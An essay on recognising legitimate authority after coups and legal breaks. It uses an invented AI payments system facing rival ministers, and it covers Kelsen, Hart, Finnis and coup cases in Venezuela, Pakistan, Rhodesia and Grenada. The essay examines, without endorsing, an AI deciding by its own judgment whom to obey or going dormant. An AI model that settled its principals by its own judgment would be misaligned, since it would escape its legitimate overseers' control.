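# Recognizing legitimate authority after revolution, state collapse or legal discontinuity

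## What it means for an AI to lose its principal

After a revolution, a state collapse or some other break in the law, people who take orders have to work out whose orders still count. Judges face this problem after a coup. Banks face it when two governments claim the same account, and soldiers, shareholders and bishops have faced versions of it too. Each group has developed its own procedures. Governments and companies have now begun to give AI systems work that consists of carrying out orders, so these systems also need a procedure for deciding whom to obey when the body that gave the orders has fallen or split.

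Suppose a finance ministry uses an AI system to pay salaries, pensions, transfers to hospitals and interest on the national debt. One morning it receives two orders. The man who has been minister for the past three years wants the army's wages paid as usual. A second man writes that parliament appointed him minister overnight after removing the president, and he wants all payments to the army stopped. Both orders use the correct forms. Each sender claims to act for the government and calls the other an impostor.

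The case is invented, but both parts of it have real counterparts. The OECD's *Governing with agentic AI* (September 2026), written by a working group of officials from several countries, describes a shift in public administration from AI that answers questions to AI that pursues goals, with a person setting the goal and the limits but not directing each step. Two banks in England received contradictory orders, and the dispute led to the UK Supreme Court's *“Maduro Board” of the Central Bank of Venezuela v “Guaidó Board”* (2021). Nicolás Maduro claimed to have won Venezuela's presidential election of May 2018, which the British government considered deeply flawed. In January 2019 the National Assembly declared that Maduro had usurped the office and that its own president, Juan Guaidó, was interim president of the country. Each man backed a different board of the central bank, and both boards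 sent instructions abroad. The Bank of England held about $1.95 billion of the central bank's gold, and Deutsche Bank owed the central bank about $120 million from a gold swap.

Neither bank picked a side. Deutsche Bank asked an English court to appoint receivers to hold the money as neutral custodians. The Bank of England kept the gold, and in May 2020 the Maduro board sued it for failing to accept instructions. Five days later, the bank asked the court to decide whose instructions it should follow.

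### Principals, agents and the source of an order

A principal is the person or body on whose behalf someone else, the agent, acts. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) uses the definition in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a standard summary of American agency law, which requires the principal to agree that the agent shall act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent to consent. The payments system is an agent in a looser sense, since it acts on another's behalf and follows another's instructions, but nobody asked for its consent.

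Agency law offers much guidance when instructions are incomplete. An agent told to send a document by overnight mail may choose the courier, because the law authorizes whatever the agent reasonably understands the task to require. The duty of loyalty fills many of the remaining gaps by requiring the agent to act for the principal's benefit rather than its own. But neither rule helps the payments system, because both assume that the agent already knows who the principal is.

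Current AI systems handle conflicting orders by ranking them by source. In the Model Spec, the rules OpenAI (2025) published for its models, the company's instructions outrank those of the business that built the application, which outrank the end user's. The model relies on the application to label each message with its source. If two instructions have equal rank, the later one replaces the earlier one. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the ranking "fundamentally unchanged".

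A system that applies such a ranking literally to the two ministers will obey whoever wrote last if both can write to the same channel. If only one of them has the password, it will obey that one, who may be the usurper. The ranking works as designed in both cases, but it was designed to settle conflicts between sources of known identity, and here the ministers dispute the identity of the source.

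### Four ways to lose a principal

Most changes of government cause no such trouble. When a party loses an election, the constitution that put it in office also determines who replaces it. A rule like this, fixed in advance, is a successor rule. The trouble starts with a break in authority, which is a change in who rules, or in the rules themselves, that the existing rules did not permit.

Overthrow is the familiar way to lose a principal. During the Libyan uprising of 2011, Britain withdrew recognition from Muammar Gaddafi's government and recognized the rebels' National Transitional Council as the country's sole governmental authority. The Council then claimed the services of everyone who worked for the Libyan government, though Gaddafi's government had not released them.

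A principal can also cease to exist without anyone taking its place. When President Siad Barre fled Mogadishu in January 1991, the factions that had driven him out turned on each other, and none came to govern all of Somalia. Even an official of the old government who was willing to serve any successor had nobody to report to.

In Venezuela, the principal split into two bodies that each claimed to be the one lawful government. Each could cite support from an institution of the old constitutional order. The National Assembly backed Guaidó, while the highest constitutional court ruled for Maduro.

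In the remaining kind, which is the hardest to detect, a government that came to office lawfully changes its founding rules in a way those rules forbid. Ian Smith's government in Southern Rhodesia did this on 11 November 1965, when it declared independence from Britain and proclaimed a new constitution without authority from the British Parliament. The same ministers went on giving orders to the same departments, so a payments system that checked only the sender's identity would not have detected the change.

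An AI that tries to identify the kind of break and then look up the rule for it will often fail, because the claimants (the people or bodies that say they rightfully hold the authority) disagree about the kind, and classifying the break means taking a side. In Venezuela in 2019, the National Assembly said that Maduro had usurped the presidency and that it was applying the constitution's own provision for a vacancy. The country's highest court held the Assembly's measures unconstitutional, so on the court's account it was the Assembly that broke the rules.

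### What the claimants are disputing

Several notions run together in disputes like these, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

A state is the lasting legal person that owns the gold, owes the debts and signs the treaties. A government is the group of people who act for the state at a given time. The UK Supreme Court kept the two separate. Everyone in the case accepted that Venezuela still existed, and the dispute was over who could speak for it. The difference matters to anyone who designs the payments system, because a coup removes the system's principal if that principal is the government of the day. If the principal is the state, it survives the coup, and the question is who may speak for it.

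A rule or an office is valid if it belongs to a legal system by that system's own tests. The legal philosophers Hans Kelsen and H. L. A. Hart disagreed about where those tests get their authority. Legitimacy is the moral or political right to rule. Effective control is the ability to govern a territory or an organization and have orders generally obeyed. A government may hold office validly but govern so badly that it has no moral claim to obedience, or it may have a strong moral claim but control no territory beyond its own offices.

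In the Venezuelan dispute these tests gave different results. Maduro had the stronger claim to effective control, and even the Guaidó board accepted that his regime exercised at least a degree of it. The British government firmly rejected his legitimacy, and its foreign secretary, Jeremy Hunt, spoke of an "illegitimate, kleptocratic" regime. The two sides disagreed about validity, though it should have been the most technical test and the easiest to settle. The Venezuelan court held in February 2019 that the statute under which Guaidó made his appointments was a nullity, and in July that his central bank board was one too. Guaidó's side replied that the judges were corrupt and were acting to support Maduro. A legal system can usually determine who holds an office within it, but only while people trust the institution that decides.

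Much therefore depends on which test the decision-maker chooses, and the same decision-maker may choose different tests at different times. Recognition of a government means that another state or a court accepts that a given body speaks for a state. In 1951 the British foreign secretary, Herbert Morrison, told the House of Commons that recognition should follow control of most of the territory and should not depend on whether Britain approved of the regime. In February 2019 the minister Alan Duncan defended recognizing Guaidó on different grounds. He argued that the Assembly had acted consistently with the Venezuelan constitution, which is a point about validity, and that repression and the flight of 3.6 million people made the circumstances exceptional, which is closer to a point about legitimacy. Duncan called the decision an exception to British policy, and it was, since Morrison's test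 would very probably have favored Maduro.

Lawyers often use an older pair of terms. A de facto government holds power in fact, and a de jure government holds it by legal right. An English judge drew roughly this distinction in 1921, in a case about property that the Soviet government had seized. The judge said that a de jure government "ought to possess the powers of sovereignty", while a de facto government really possesses them, perhaps wrongfully. But the terms have other uses. Morrison used both to describe degrees of control. A regime was the de facto government if it controlled most of the territory and seemed likely to keep it, and the de jure government if it was also firmly established. The international lawyer Stefan Talmon has counted six senses of "de facto government" in the writings of states and scholars.

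In the Venezuelan case, the Court of Appeal reasoned that Britain might have recognized Guaidó as president de jure while implicitly accepting Maduro as president de facto. The UK Supreme Court rejected this because the government's statement clearly recognized Guaidó, which left no room for implied recognition of his rival. The distinction between de jure and de facto recognition is now unlikely to be of use in British courts. It remains useful for describing a situation, but an agent cannot use it to decide whom to obey in the difficult cases, where the de facto and de jure holders are different people.

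### How far human practice carries over

The human procedures are worth studying because people have long faced this problem with real stakes, and no rule for AI has a comparable record. The Bank of England was party to such a case in 1804, after the Swiss Revolution, two centuries before Venezuela's rival boards wrote to it.

Still, those procedures developed around human agents, and the most important difference with AI systems is the number of copies that can act on the same rule. A ministry with ten thousand clerks would take time to change sides. Some clerks obey the new minister, some obey the old one, some stay at home, and over days or weeks it becomes clear whether the ministry as a whole will follow. One AI model may run in thousands of copies, and OpenAI describes its highest-ranking rules as fixed for all instances of a model. If a claimant passes the test in such a rule, every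 copy will accept that claimant at once, and any error in the rule will affect them all.

The closest documented worry comes from corporate finance. According to PYMNTS's *What Happens When 10,000 Treasury Agents Make the Same Decision?* (2026), the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, warned that AI agents managing company cash could create "herd behavior" if they come from similar models and pursue similar objectives. The same mechanism applies to coups, in that decisions that used to be independent of each other no longer are.

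The rule of obeying whoever has effective control becomes mostly circular if AI does enough of a government's work. Effective control consists largely of being obeyed, so the AI's choice of whom to obey does much to determine who has control. For example, a claimant whose orders the payments system carries out can pay the army. A single clerk who applied the same rule would hardly affect the result.

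An official who cannot tell whom she serves, or who dislikes the answer, can also resign. She then serves neither side, and other people can see that she has left. An AI has no real equivalent. Riedl and Desai point out that software, unlike a human agent, does not agree to act under the principal's control, so it has no consent to withdraw. They add that human agents face financial and even criminal penalties for misconduct. A clerk who pays the wrong side may have to answer for it in court if the other side wins, so she has a reason to be careful that the payments system lacks.

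An AI could go dormant, that is, withdraw from active work, when it is no longer clear whom it serves. This often favors one claimant over another, even though it looks neutral. For example, if a payments system goes dormant, pensioners and soldiers are not paid, which puts a claimant who depends on those soldiers at a disadvantage.

Finally, an official usually has more evidence than an AI system. She can telephone a colleague, or look out of the window to see whose troops are in the square. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) concedes that the company's assistant can rely only on what is observable in the current interaction. A system with access to the news has more information, but one of the claimants may control the channels through which it learns of a coup.

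### Three questions for any procedure

A procedure for resolving disputed authority, for human agents or for AI, must specify what evidence to consider, who decides, and what happens while the answer is unknown. These choices can vary independently. A judge and a foreign minister may draw different conclusions from the same evidence of control, and two procedures that would eventually name the same claimant may treat the agent very differently in the meantime.

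In the Venezuelan case, the decisive evidence was a statement from the British government, because the British executive had the power to decide who was president. Lord Atkin had stated the principle in 1939: the state "cannot speak with two voices" on such a matter. The lower courts made no finding about who actually controlled Venezuela, since the questions before them did not require one. During the dispute, receivers that Deutsche Bank had requested in May 2019 held the bank's money. In December 2021 the Supreme Court held that English courts must treat Guaidó as president, but it sent the case back to the Commercial Court to decide what effect, if any, to give the Venezuelan judgments against his appointments. Until that court ruled, neither bank had a final answer about whose instructions to follow.

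## Where a legal order gets its authority: Kelsen, Hart and their critics

A driver in an English town gets a parking fine. She owes the money because a county council by-law sets the penalty. The council made the by-law under a power it got from a minister's order, and the minister made the order under an Act of Parliament. If she asks why the Act should bind her, a lawyer can only answer that in England whatever Parliament enacts is law. Hart traces the validity of an Oxfordshire County Council by-law through the same steps in *The Foundations of a Legal System*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He also stops at the rule that whatever Parliament enacts is law, because no further rule provides a test for its validity.

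A written constitution adds links to the chain of legal authority, but the chain still ends with people whom no law authorized. *Legal Revolutions* (Green 2005) begins with an American rule that requires certain lawyers to report securities violations. The Securities and Exchange Commission issued the rule under an Act of 2002, which Congress passed under its constitutional power to regulate commerce among the states. State conventions had brought the Constitution into force under its own Article VII, but no law authorized the delegates who wrote that article. If a historian found such a law, it would become the last link, and its makers would lack legal authority instead.

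This is why the chain cannot end in another enacted law. Either an earlier law gave that law's makers the power to enact it, and the chain continues, or none did, and the fact that they enacted it does not explain why anyone should obey it. A law cannot supply its own authority either. Hopton (1978) points out in *Grundnorm and Constitution* that the constitution Ian Smith's government proclaimed in Rhodesia in 1965 declared its own validity and claimed no authority from the 1961 constitution. But anyone who doubts that Smith's ministers could make law will also doubt that declaration.

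### The basic norm

In *The Dynamic Aspect of Law*, an extract from the 1967 English edition of his *Pure Theory of Law*, Kelsen argues that the chain of legal authority cannot end in a fact, such as an assembly's having met and voted, because facts alone cannot establish what people ought to do. He gives the example of a believer who says that the Ten Commandments are binding because God issued them on Mount Sinai. Even if God did issue them, they bind the believer only if people ought to obey God.

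A constitution needs a similar premise, which Kelsen calls the basic norm, or *Grundnorm*. Its short form is "One ought to behave as the constitution prescribes." He means the historically first constitution, from which later ones descend by lawful amendment. Nobody enacts the basic norm, since its author would need authority from a still higher norm. People presuppose it whenever they treat a parking fine as a debt and not just a stranger's demand for money. In a later article, quoted in *When and why does the Grundnorm Change?* (Harris, 1971), Kelsen called the basic norm a fiction because it has the form of a command that nobody ever gave.

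Judges have sometimes confused the basic norm with the constitution. Hopton observes that a government can set up a constitution, but that it makes little sense to say it has set up an assumption that legal scholars make. The basic norm also does not imply that the constitution is good. Kelsen held that law could have any content, provided that it was made in the way the legal order prescribes.

### Revolution and effectiveness

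Under what Kelsen calls the principle of legitimacy, a law stays valid until it expires or someone ends it in a way that the legal order permits. The principle has nothing to do with a moral right to rule. It does not apply in a revolution, which Kelsen defines as any change or replacement of the constitution that the constitution did not provide for. Such a change is a revolution whether or not anyone uses force, and whether a crowd, a few officers or the government makes it. Smith's declaration of independence was therefore a revolution by Kelsen's definition.

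A revolution in this sense may change little else. The framers of the US Constitution ignored the procedure for amending the Articles of Confederation, the country's earlier constitution. Green concludes that they probably carried out a legal revolution, though politics and the economy went on much as before. An amendment that abolished private property would transform the country, but it would not be a legal revolution if Congress and the states followed the prescribed procedure.

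For Kelsen, a revolution succeeds when the new constitution becomes effective, meaning that people by and large apply and obey the norms made under it. Lawyers then presuppose that people ought to follow the new constitution instead of the old one. If the revolution fails, the old constitution remains in force and the revolutionaries' acts are treason under it.

Kelsen argued that effectiveness is a condition of legal validity, but that the reason for validity is always the basic norm. He compared this to the way a man must eat to stay alive, although living is not the same thing as eating. Law, for Kelsen, is therefore not simply whatever the winner can enforce. He supported this distinction well by pointing out that people can break a valid law, which would be impossible if the law only described what they do. A legal order can survive a fair amount of disobedience, though a single law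 that nobody ever applies or obeys may lose its validity.

After a coup, however, the distinction matters less than Kelsen's insistence on it suggests. The basic norm refers only to a constitution that is actually effective, so if someone has decided to treat one of two rival constitutions as law, effectiveness determines which one.

Suppose a general announces that he has suspended the constitution but that every other law stays in force. Unless the constitution gave him that power, this is a revolution in Kelsen's sense. If the general prevails, a driver owes the same fine as before, under a by-law with the same wording. But Kelsen would object to saying that the by-law "remains" valid. On his account, the new order has adopted it, as German law once adopted Roman law, and it is now valid only because the new order accepts it. Any protection the old constitution gave some laws against easy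 repeal is gone unless the general chose to keep it.

### An authorization from international law

Kelsen also extended the chain beyond the first constitution. In a passage that *The Drive towards Substance in Kelsen's Pure Theory of Law* (2026) examines, he argued that international law contains a principle of effectiveness, which authorizes any power that actually establishes itself. A usurper who broke his own country's constitution would then have authority under international law as soon as his rule became effective. His new constitution would rest on an existing legal rule, and only international law would need a basic norm in the full sense.

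Kelsen allowed that a lawyer could instead start from her own country's legal order and treat international law as valid because that order accepted it. According to *The Drive towards Substance in Kelsen's Pure Theory of Law*, he often attributed this choice to a preference for cosmopolitanism or nationalism, which is an odd basis for the authority of every government.

Harris doubted the premises. He called it highly controversial that international law contains such a principle, and pointed out that international law overrides national law in some countries but not others. Kelsen had deduced both claims from his concept of validity without consulting the law of actual countries. If the claims were true, judges anywhere could accept a successful usurper on the authority of international law, whether or not other states had recognized him. But international law would still authorize him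 only once he had succeeded, so it would not help a judge on the morning after a coup.

### Hart's rule of recognition

Hart agreed that every chain of validity stops at a last rule, but he thought it misleading to say that lawyers presuppose its validity. Courts and officials identify the law by shared tests, such as enactment by Parliament. Hart called the rule that contains these tests the rule of recognition, and he held that it exists only in the practice of using it. He compared asking whether this rule is valid to asking whether the metre bar in Paris, then the ultimate test of measurements in metres, is itself correct. The rule's content is a question of fact, which an observer can answer by watching how courts decide cases. Hart saw no need for a further norm that people ought to obey a constitution if officials already use it in this way.

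On this account a legal system exists when most people obey the law, from whatever motive, and officials accept the rule of recognition as a common standard and criticize colleagues who depart from it. The driver may pay her fine only because she fears the bailiffs, but if each judge followed Acts of Parliament purely out of personal habit and did not mind when others ignored them, the country would no longer have a single legal system.

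Hart's account is circular, because the practice of officials determines what the law is, and the law determines who is an official. Hardly anyone notices this in a settled country. But when two ministers claim the same office after a coup, an observer who wants to know what officials accept must first decide which minister counts as an official. Hart's student Joseph Raz gave special importance to officials who apply the law, above all judges. That helps when a coup leaves the judges in place, as in Rhodesia, but helps little when each side has its own court.

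Hart's approach also requires evidence from cases in which the old and new orders call for different decisions. Under the general who has suspended the constitution, parking cases would not show which order magistrates accept, because a magistrate who still follows the old constitution and one who now follows the general will both enforce the by-law. Their decisions will differ only when the general issues a decree that the constitution forbids, and that may not happen for weeks.

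### When the practice breaks down

Hart considered several situations in which the population generally stops obeying a legal system but courts, at home or in exile, may still apply its tests of validity. In a revolution, people inside the country make a rival claim to govern, though they may only replace the people in office illegally and leave the constitution as it was. In an enemy occupation, an outside power makes the rival claim. Order can also collapse because of bandits who have no wish to govern.

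Hart did not think anyone could fix the moment when the old legal system ceases to exist. While it still has a considerable chance of being restored, nobody can say without qualification that it has ended. The claim that a legal system exists, he wrote, is so general that it is "not verified or falsified by what happens in short spaces of time". A government that returns after a long interruption can also pass a law declaring that its legal system was in force throughout, even if in fact it was not, and its courts must then apply that law to everything that happened in between.

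Officials can also divide among themselves. In South Africa in the 1950s, the courts declared legislative measures invalid. The legislature created a special court to hear appeals from those judgments, and it reversed them. The ordinary courts then held that the special court's judgments were void. If the government had not given up, the two sides could have kept canceling each other's decisions forever. Most legal business went on as usual, and Hart thought it would have been misleading to say that the legal system had ended.

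Courts sometimes win such disputes by deciding them. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, the next chapter of the book, Hart gives the example of the English Court of Criminal Appeal, which ruled that it could depart from its own precedents on matters concerning a person's liberty. Nobody could have said with confidence beforehand that it had that power, but other courts accepted the ruling, and lawyers could then claim that the power had always been there. "Here all that succeeds is success," Hart wrote. He added that courts can do this largely because of the prestige they have earned in ordinary cases, and that a dispute may divide a society too deeply for any court to settle it. A general who has just suspended the constitution lacks that prestige, which gives him a reason to keep the judges who have it. Hopton presumes that Smith's government let the Rhodesian courts continue because it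 wanted to look respectable.

### Judges who help to create what they measure

In the Rhodesian cases, the legal scholar A. M. Honoré objected that the rule of obeying whoever has effective control is circular for judges too. Effectiveness includes obedience by the courts, so a court that asks whether a constitution is effective is partly asking whether it will obey that constitution itself. Another critic, R. W. M. Dias, wrote that the judges kept "cementing effectiveness layer by layer" until they could treat their own work as an objective fact.

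Harris was more sympathetic to the judges. As Hopton reports his view, accepting a new basic norm requires only deciding to interpret the laws as a consistent whole, which someone can do without approving of the new rulers. Two rival constitutions contradict each other, so a lawyer who wants a consistent account has to leave one out. Harris thought a judge could do this as well as a scholar could.

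Hopton replied that a scholar describes a constitution after the courts have accepted it, whereas a judge has to decide whether to accept it. No higher law is left to guide that decision, so Hopton considered it entirely political, even if the judge claims only to be recognizing facts. Hopton seems right, at least while the outcome is still open. Late in his career, Kelsen himself dismissed as a "foolish opinion" the idea that his theory bound judges as legal norms do. He had meant to explain what lawyers assume when they describe a working legal order, and he could leave "by and large effective" vague because he did not design it as a test for deciding cases.

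### Finnis on why laws survive

John Finnis, an Oxford legal philosopher, questioned the assumption that every other law needs a new basis after a break in the constitution. He criticized Kelsen's definition of revolution in a 1973 essay, "Revolutions and Continuity of Law", and looks back on the argument in *Philosophy of Law* (Finnis 2011). He holds that no fact by itself gives anyone a reason to act, so people who treat a thirty-year-old law as binding today must think that some good comes of doing so. The goods he names include clear rules that can change with circumstances, enough stability for long-term investment, and fairness, because those who benefited when others obeyed the rules should obey them in turn.

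A coup removes none of these needs. Finnis also distinguishes a set of rules from the society that has them, though lawyers call both a legal system. The society normally outlasts the coup, which helps explain why its rules persist. On this view, the driver owes her fine because the town still needs parking rules and other drivers have been paying. The law's continuation did not depend on the general's permission, so his announcement that he was keeping it in force added nothing. If he loses power a month later, nobody has to ask whether the by-law lapsed in the meantime.

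Raz would object that this makes the law harder to identify. In his view, people can establish what the law is from social facts alone, such as who enacted what, without arguing about what is good. That is attractive when people disagree about values, as rival governments do. But a coup produces two sets of social facts, parliament's enactments and the general's decrees. Finnis asks Raz's school, "why these facts, not those?", and the people who run the payments system face the same question when two ministers write to them.

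Finnis's own answer is open to abuse. He argues that rulers may sometimes have to act against the law, even the constitution, to protect the community from a serious threat. Generals who suspend constitutions usually claim to be doing this. Finnis can reply that the threat must be real and that serious injustice in how a law was made can defeat the duty to obey it. But someone still has to judge whether the threat is real, and the generals will say that it is.

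### The first day

In 1789 the question took weeks to settle. On 17 June the commoners in the Estates-General, an assembly summoned by the king of France, renamed themselves the National Assembly. Three days later they announced that they would give the country a constitution. Green finds it unclear whether the events of June changed the legal order, since even members of the Assembly commonly thought that a constitution would need the king's approval. By August, after the storming of the Bastille, the Assembly's authority no longer depended on the king. A tax official who received conflicting orders in late June could not have used Kelsen's test or Hart's to choose between them, because neither general obedience nor official practice had settled.

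The theories are still of some use on the first day. An agent can check events against the constitution's own rules for changing it, and will often find a break well before anyone knows who will win. It can ignore a decree's statement that it is valid, since a usurper's decree would contain the same statement. It can also separate instructions that are valid only if one side has authority from those that are valid either way. If the general has kept every ordinary law, pensions are due under both his legal order and the old constitution, so a payments system can pay them without choosing between the two. But a decree that stops the salaries of members of parliament has authority only if the general does. Making only the payments that are due either way will not keep the agent out of the conflict, however, since these may include the army's wages.

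For instructions that do depend on the dispute, Hart's caution gives the old order a slight advantage, because on the first day nobody is entitled to say that it has ended. But that caution concerns only which legal system exists. Hart thought that a person could regard a law as valid and still accept a moral rule against obeying it, which Kelsen denied. If Hart was right, an agent that knew for certain which order was valid would still need a reason to serve it. Finnis finds such reasons in the needs that law meets and the community it protects, but in the first hours both ministers will claim that those reasons support them.

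## How courts have judged successful coups

Pakistan's Supreme Court ruled on a coup twenty days after it happened. On 7 October 1958 President Iskander Mirza abrogated the constitution, dissolved the legislatures and declared martial law, four months before an election that his circle expected to lose. The Court was about to hear four criminal appeals that depended on rights in the constitution Mirza had abolished, so it had to decide whether that constitution still existed. In *State v. Dosso*, on 27 October, it held that the constitution was gone and that Mirza's decrees were the new legal order.

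Judges in other former British colonies soon faced the same question, and they consulted each other's rulings because common law courts treat foreign rulings as persuasive. *Jurisprudence of Successful Treason* (Mahmud, 1994) examined all thirteen known judgments of this kind, from *Dosso* to a 1989 case. The judgments contain several incompatible tests.

### Success as the only test

Chief Justice Muhammad Munir took his test in *Dosso* from Kelsen's theory of revolution. He held that once the new rulers could make the inhabitants conform, the revolution became a "law-creating fact", and nobody could judge it by the constitution it had destroyed. Munir thought it irrelevant whether the motive was patriotic or sordid. He also concluded that fundamental rights had disappeared, because the new rulers had not enacted any.

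Munir cited no evidence that Pakistanis were conforming to the new order. On the evening of the judgment, three generals told Mirza that the army wanted him to leave. He left, but the military regime lasted another eleven years. The Court was therefore right about which order would prevail, but an official who read the judgment as a reason to obey Mirza personally would have been wrong that same day.

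Uganda's High Court adopted the test in 1966. Prime Minister Milton Obote had suspended parliament that February. According to Kirkby's *Inventing Necessity*, members of parliament found a new constitution in their pigeonholes on 15 April and debated it with soldiers around them. The opposition walked out, and the remaining members passed it by 55 votes to 4. Michael Matovu, a county chief whom the government had detained under emergency rules, argued that the 1962 constitution still protected him.

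The government replied that making a constitution was a political act, which no court could examine. The judges disagreed and examined the constitution, but they upheld it, finding the reasoning in *Dosso* "irresistible and unassailable". They considered evidence, mostly affidavits in which many officials swore that the new constitution was working and that the people had accepted it, and nobody contradicted them. Peftinas (2025) observes in *Unconstitutional Legality* that the court never explained what it meant by acceptance.

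### Rhodesia, where the old government had not given up

In Rhodesia, unlike in Pakistan and Uganda, a rival government remained to contest the coup. When Ian Smith's government declared independence in November 1965, the British governor dismissed the cabinet and told public servants, including judges, to carry on with their normal work without assisting the rebellion. Five days after the declaration, the British Parliament took back the powers of the Rhodesian legislature. Smith kept control of the civil service and the armed forces anyway, and the judges stayed on the bench.

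Shortly before the declaration, the government detained Daniel Madzimbamuto, a political activist. The state of emergency that authorized his detention expired in February 1966, but the government kept holding him under a regulation based on Smith's new constitution. His wife challenged the detention, so the courts had to decide whether Smith's ministers could make law.

The two trial judges held that Rhodesia's new constitution and government were both unlawful. They accepted that a successful revolution could create law in an independent country, but Rhodesia was still a British colony. They still upheld the government's measures where a lawful government could have taken them under the 1961 constitution. One judge relied on the need to avoid a legal vacuum and the other on public policy.

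On appeal in January 1968, five judges split three ways. Two held that Smith's government was fully lawful within Rhodesia and that its constitution was binding. Chief Justice Hugh Beadle and one colleague called it a de facto government, which could do anything its predecessor could lawfully have done, but no more. Beadle considered a government de facto if it seemed likely to stay in control, and de jure if a judge could say with more confidence that it was likely to. He found that the regulation used against Madzimbamuto exceeded even a de facto government's powers, because it went beyond the emergency powers statute of 1960.

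The fifth judge, John Fieldsend, denied that the government had any lawful status. The 1961 constitution had created his court, and he did not think the court could preside over that constitution's replacement. He would enforce a measure only if the orderly running of the country reasonably required it, if it left citizens' rights under the old constitution intact, and if it did not help entrench the usurpers.

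The 1961 constitution allowed an appeal to the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London. Smith and his justice minister swore in affidavits that they would not give effect to any ruling from it, and Beadle concluded that an appeal would have no practical effect. Fieldsend resigned over this in March. The Privy Council heard the case anyway and reversed the decision. It held that a court could not treat the usurper as lawful for any purpose while the lawful government was still trying to regain control. It did not dispute the results in *Dosso* and *Matovu*, where one side had clearly won. Lord Pearce dissented because he would have given effect to some of the regime's routine acts.

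The Rhodesian court then refused to follow the Privy Council in London, and a second judge resigned. In *R. v. Ndhlovu*, later in 1968, the court declared that Smith's government had become the de jure government, reasoning that Britain would not remove it in the foreseeable future.

The two courts largely agreed on the facts. Smith governed, and Britain objected. Beadle asked who would win, while the Privy Council asked whether the lawful ruler was still contesting Smith's rule. The problem with Beadle's test is that it makes a judge's forecast a source of law, while the Privy Council's could keep an ousted government lawful for as long as it maintains its claim, even if it has no prospect of returning.

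The judges' own circumstances also affected their rulings. Smith's officials enforced Beadle's orders and could have replaced him, but they had no power over the judges in London. Mahmud adds that the Privy Council was following the British government's position, and that every judge of Rhodesia's higher courts belonged to the white minority, whose rule the declaration was meant to preserve. Beadle's forecast held for about eleven years. After independence under majority rule in 1980, Fieldsend became Zimbabwe's first chief justice.

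### A refusal that came four months late

In 1972 Pakistan's Supreme Court overruled *Dosso* in *Asma Jilani v. Government of the Punjab*. General Yahya Khan had taken power in March 1969, when the president resigned and handed the administration to the army. The Court held that Yahya had usurped power and that the army's duty to restore order did not entitle it to abrogate the constitution.

The judges criticized Munir for using Kelsen's theory as a rule for deciding cases, which Kelsen himself had denied it was. They said validity could come only from people's habitual obedience, which twenty days could not establish. The Court also noted that Munir had been involved in drafting the martial law order he later upheld. Justice Yaqub Ali wrote that courts should call a usurper's rule illegal and that the usurper should be tried for treason as soon as he lost control of the means of coercion.

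A Pakistani commentator whom Mahmud quotes remarked that "the courts have yet to dismount a leader on horseback." Yahya had already given up power in December 1971, after a civil war that split the country, and the Court ruled the following April.

The judges also could not treat everything Yahya had done as void, because the civilians now in office had won an election in 1970 under rules that his regime had written. The Court therefore "condoned" some of the usurper's acts without calling them lawful. These were closed transactions, acts that the old constitution would have allowed, acts that the ordinary running of the state required, and acts that promoted the good of the people, though the Court did not say how to measure that good. It excluded acts meant to entrench the usurper, but the clause about the people's good proved more important five years later.

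### Necessity

The doctrine of necessity allows a court to uphold an act that breaks the constitution because strict obedience would do greater harm. Its modern history in these cases begins in Pakistan. For seven years after independence, the country's Constituent Assembly passed constitutional laws without the assent of the Governor-General, the British Crown's representative. In 1955 Pakistan's highest court held that the laws were invalid without his assent. The ruling also invalidated much of the legal system, so the court then let the Governor-General validate the laws retroactively. It limited this power to the existing lawful ruler, to measures needed to preserve the state, and to the period before a proper legislature could take over.

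Cyprus's Supreme Court used the doctrine of necessity in 1964, when power-sharing between Greek and Turkish Cypriots had broken down and the constitution had no provision for a deadlock. The court required that the necessity be unavoidable, that no other remedy exist, and that the response be proportionate and temporary.

In these cases judges were preserving a legal order that could not function under its own rules. In *Begum Nusrat Bhutto v. Chief of Army Staff* (1977), Pakistan's Supreme Court extended the doctrine to a general who had overthrown the government. After a disputed election and mass protests, General Zia-ul-Haq declared martial law on 5 July 1977 and detained the prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto. Mindful of *Jilani* and of a new constitution that made subverting it treason, Zia announced that parts of the constitution were merely "in abeyance". Bhutto's wife petitioned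 for his release. Within two days of the Court agreeing to hear her petition, the regime removed Chief Justice Yaqub Ali.

The remaining judges neither revived *Dosso* nor called Zia a usurper. They described his rule as a phase of "constitutional deviation dictated by necessity". They relied for the facts mainly on a speech Zia had given on the day of the coup. They insisted that the constitution was still supreme and that they could review what he did, but they let him amend the constitution and do whatever promoted the good of the people. In 1981 the regime barred the courts from reviewing its orders and required judges to swear a new oath. Nineteen judges lost their posts, including Anwarul Haq, who had written the main opinion in Zia's favor. Martial law lasted until the end of 1985.

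Peftinas argues that necessity can never justify suspending or changing the constitution, as the Court allowed Zia to do, because the doctrine draws its authority from the constitution. On this view, the doctrine should apply only when obeying the constitution would make the constitution or the legal order unworkable. Beadle had objected more simply in Rhodesia that nobody may profit from a necessity of his own making.

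In 1988, Lesotho's High Court thought that after a coup, judges could properly use the doctrine of necessity to uphold a particular act if this was needed for society to go on functioning, but not to justify the seizure of power itself.

### Asking whether the people agree

Some judges kept the test of success but added a requirement of consent. The leading case came from Grenada, where a leftist party, the New Jewel Movement, overthrew an elected but notoriously corrupt prime minister in March 1979. Its People's Revolutionary Government set up new courts. In October 1983 a faction killed the revolutionary prime minister, and American and Caribbean forces invaded. Nineteen people tried for the killings argued that the court was illegal because the revolutionaries had created it.

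In *Mitchell v. Director of Public Prosecutions*, the president of Grenada's Court of Appeal, Justice Haynes, set four conditions for a revolutionary government to become lawful. It must be firmly established, with no rival government. The people must generally obey it. They must do so because they support it, not out of fear. It must not appear oppressive or undemocratic. Haynes said he did not want ambitious officers to think that a few years in power would make their rule lawful.

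He found that the revolutionaries had met the first two conditions but that the evidence of popular support was insufficient. He asked why, if they had been popular, they had waited so long to hold an election. The chief justice in the court below had been certain that most people welcomed the revolution, partly "because I was a part of the system and I know". A third judge, Justice Liverpool, inferred support because people had paid their taxes without resistance and many countries had recognized the government. The appeal judges agreed that the court could still try the defendants on grounds of necessity, because Grenada had no other court.

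In 1988, Lesotho's chief justice rejected the requirement that people support a new regime for it to be lawful. He thought that people who submit out of weakness or fear have still accepted the new order, and that judges should not examine why they submitted. His test is easier to apply because judges can observe obedience but not motives. However, it also allows a regime to gain lawful authority through intimidation.

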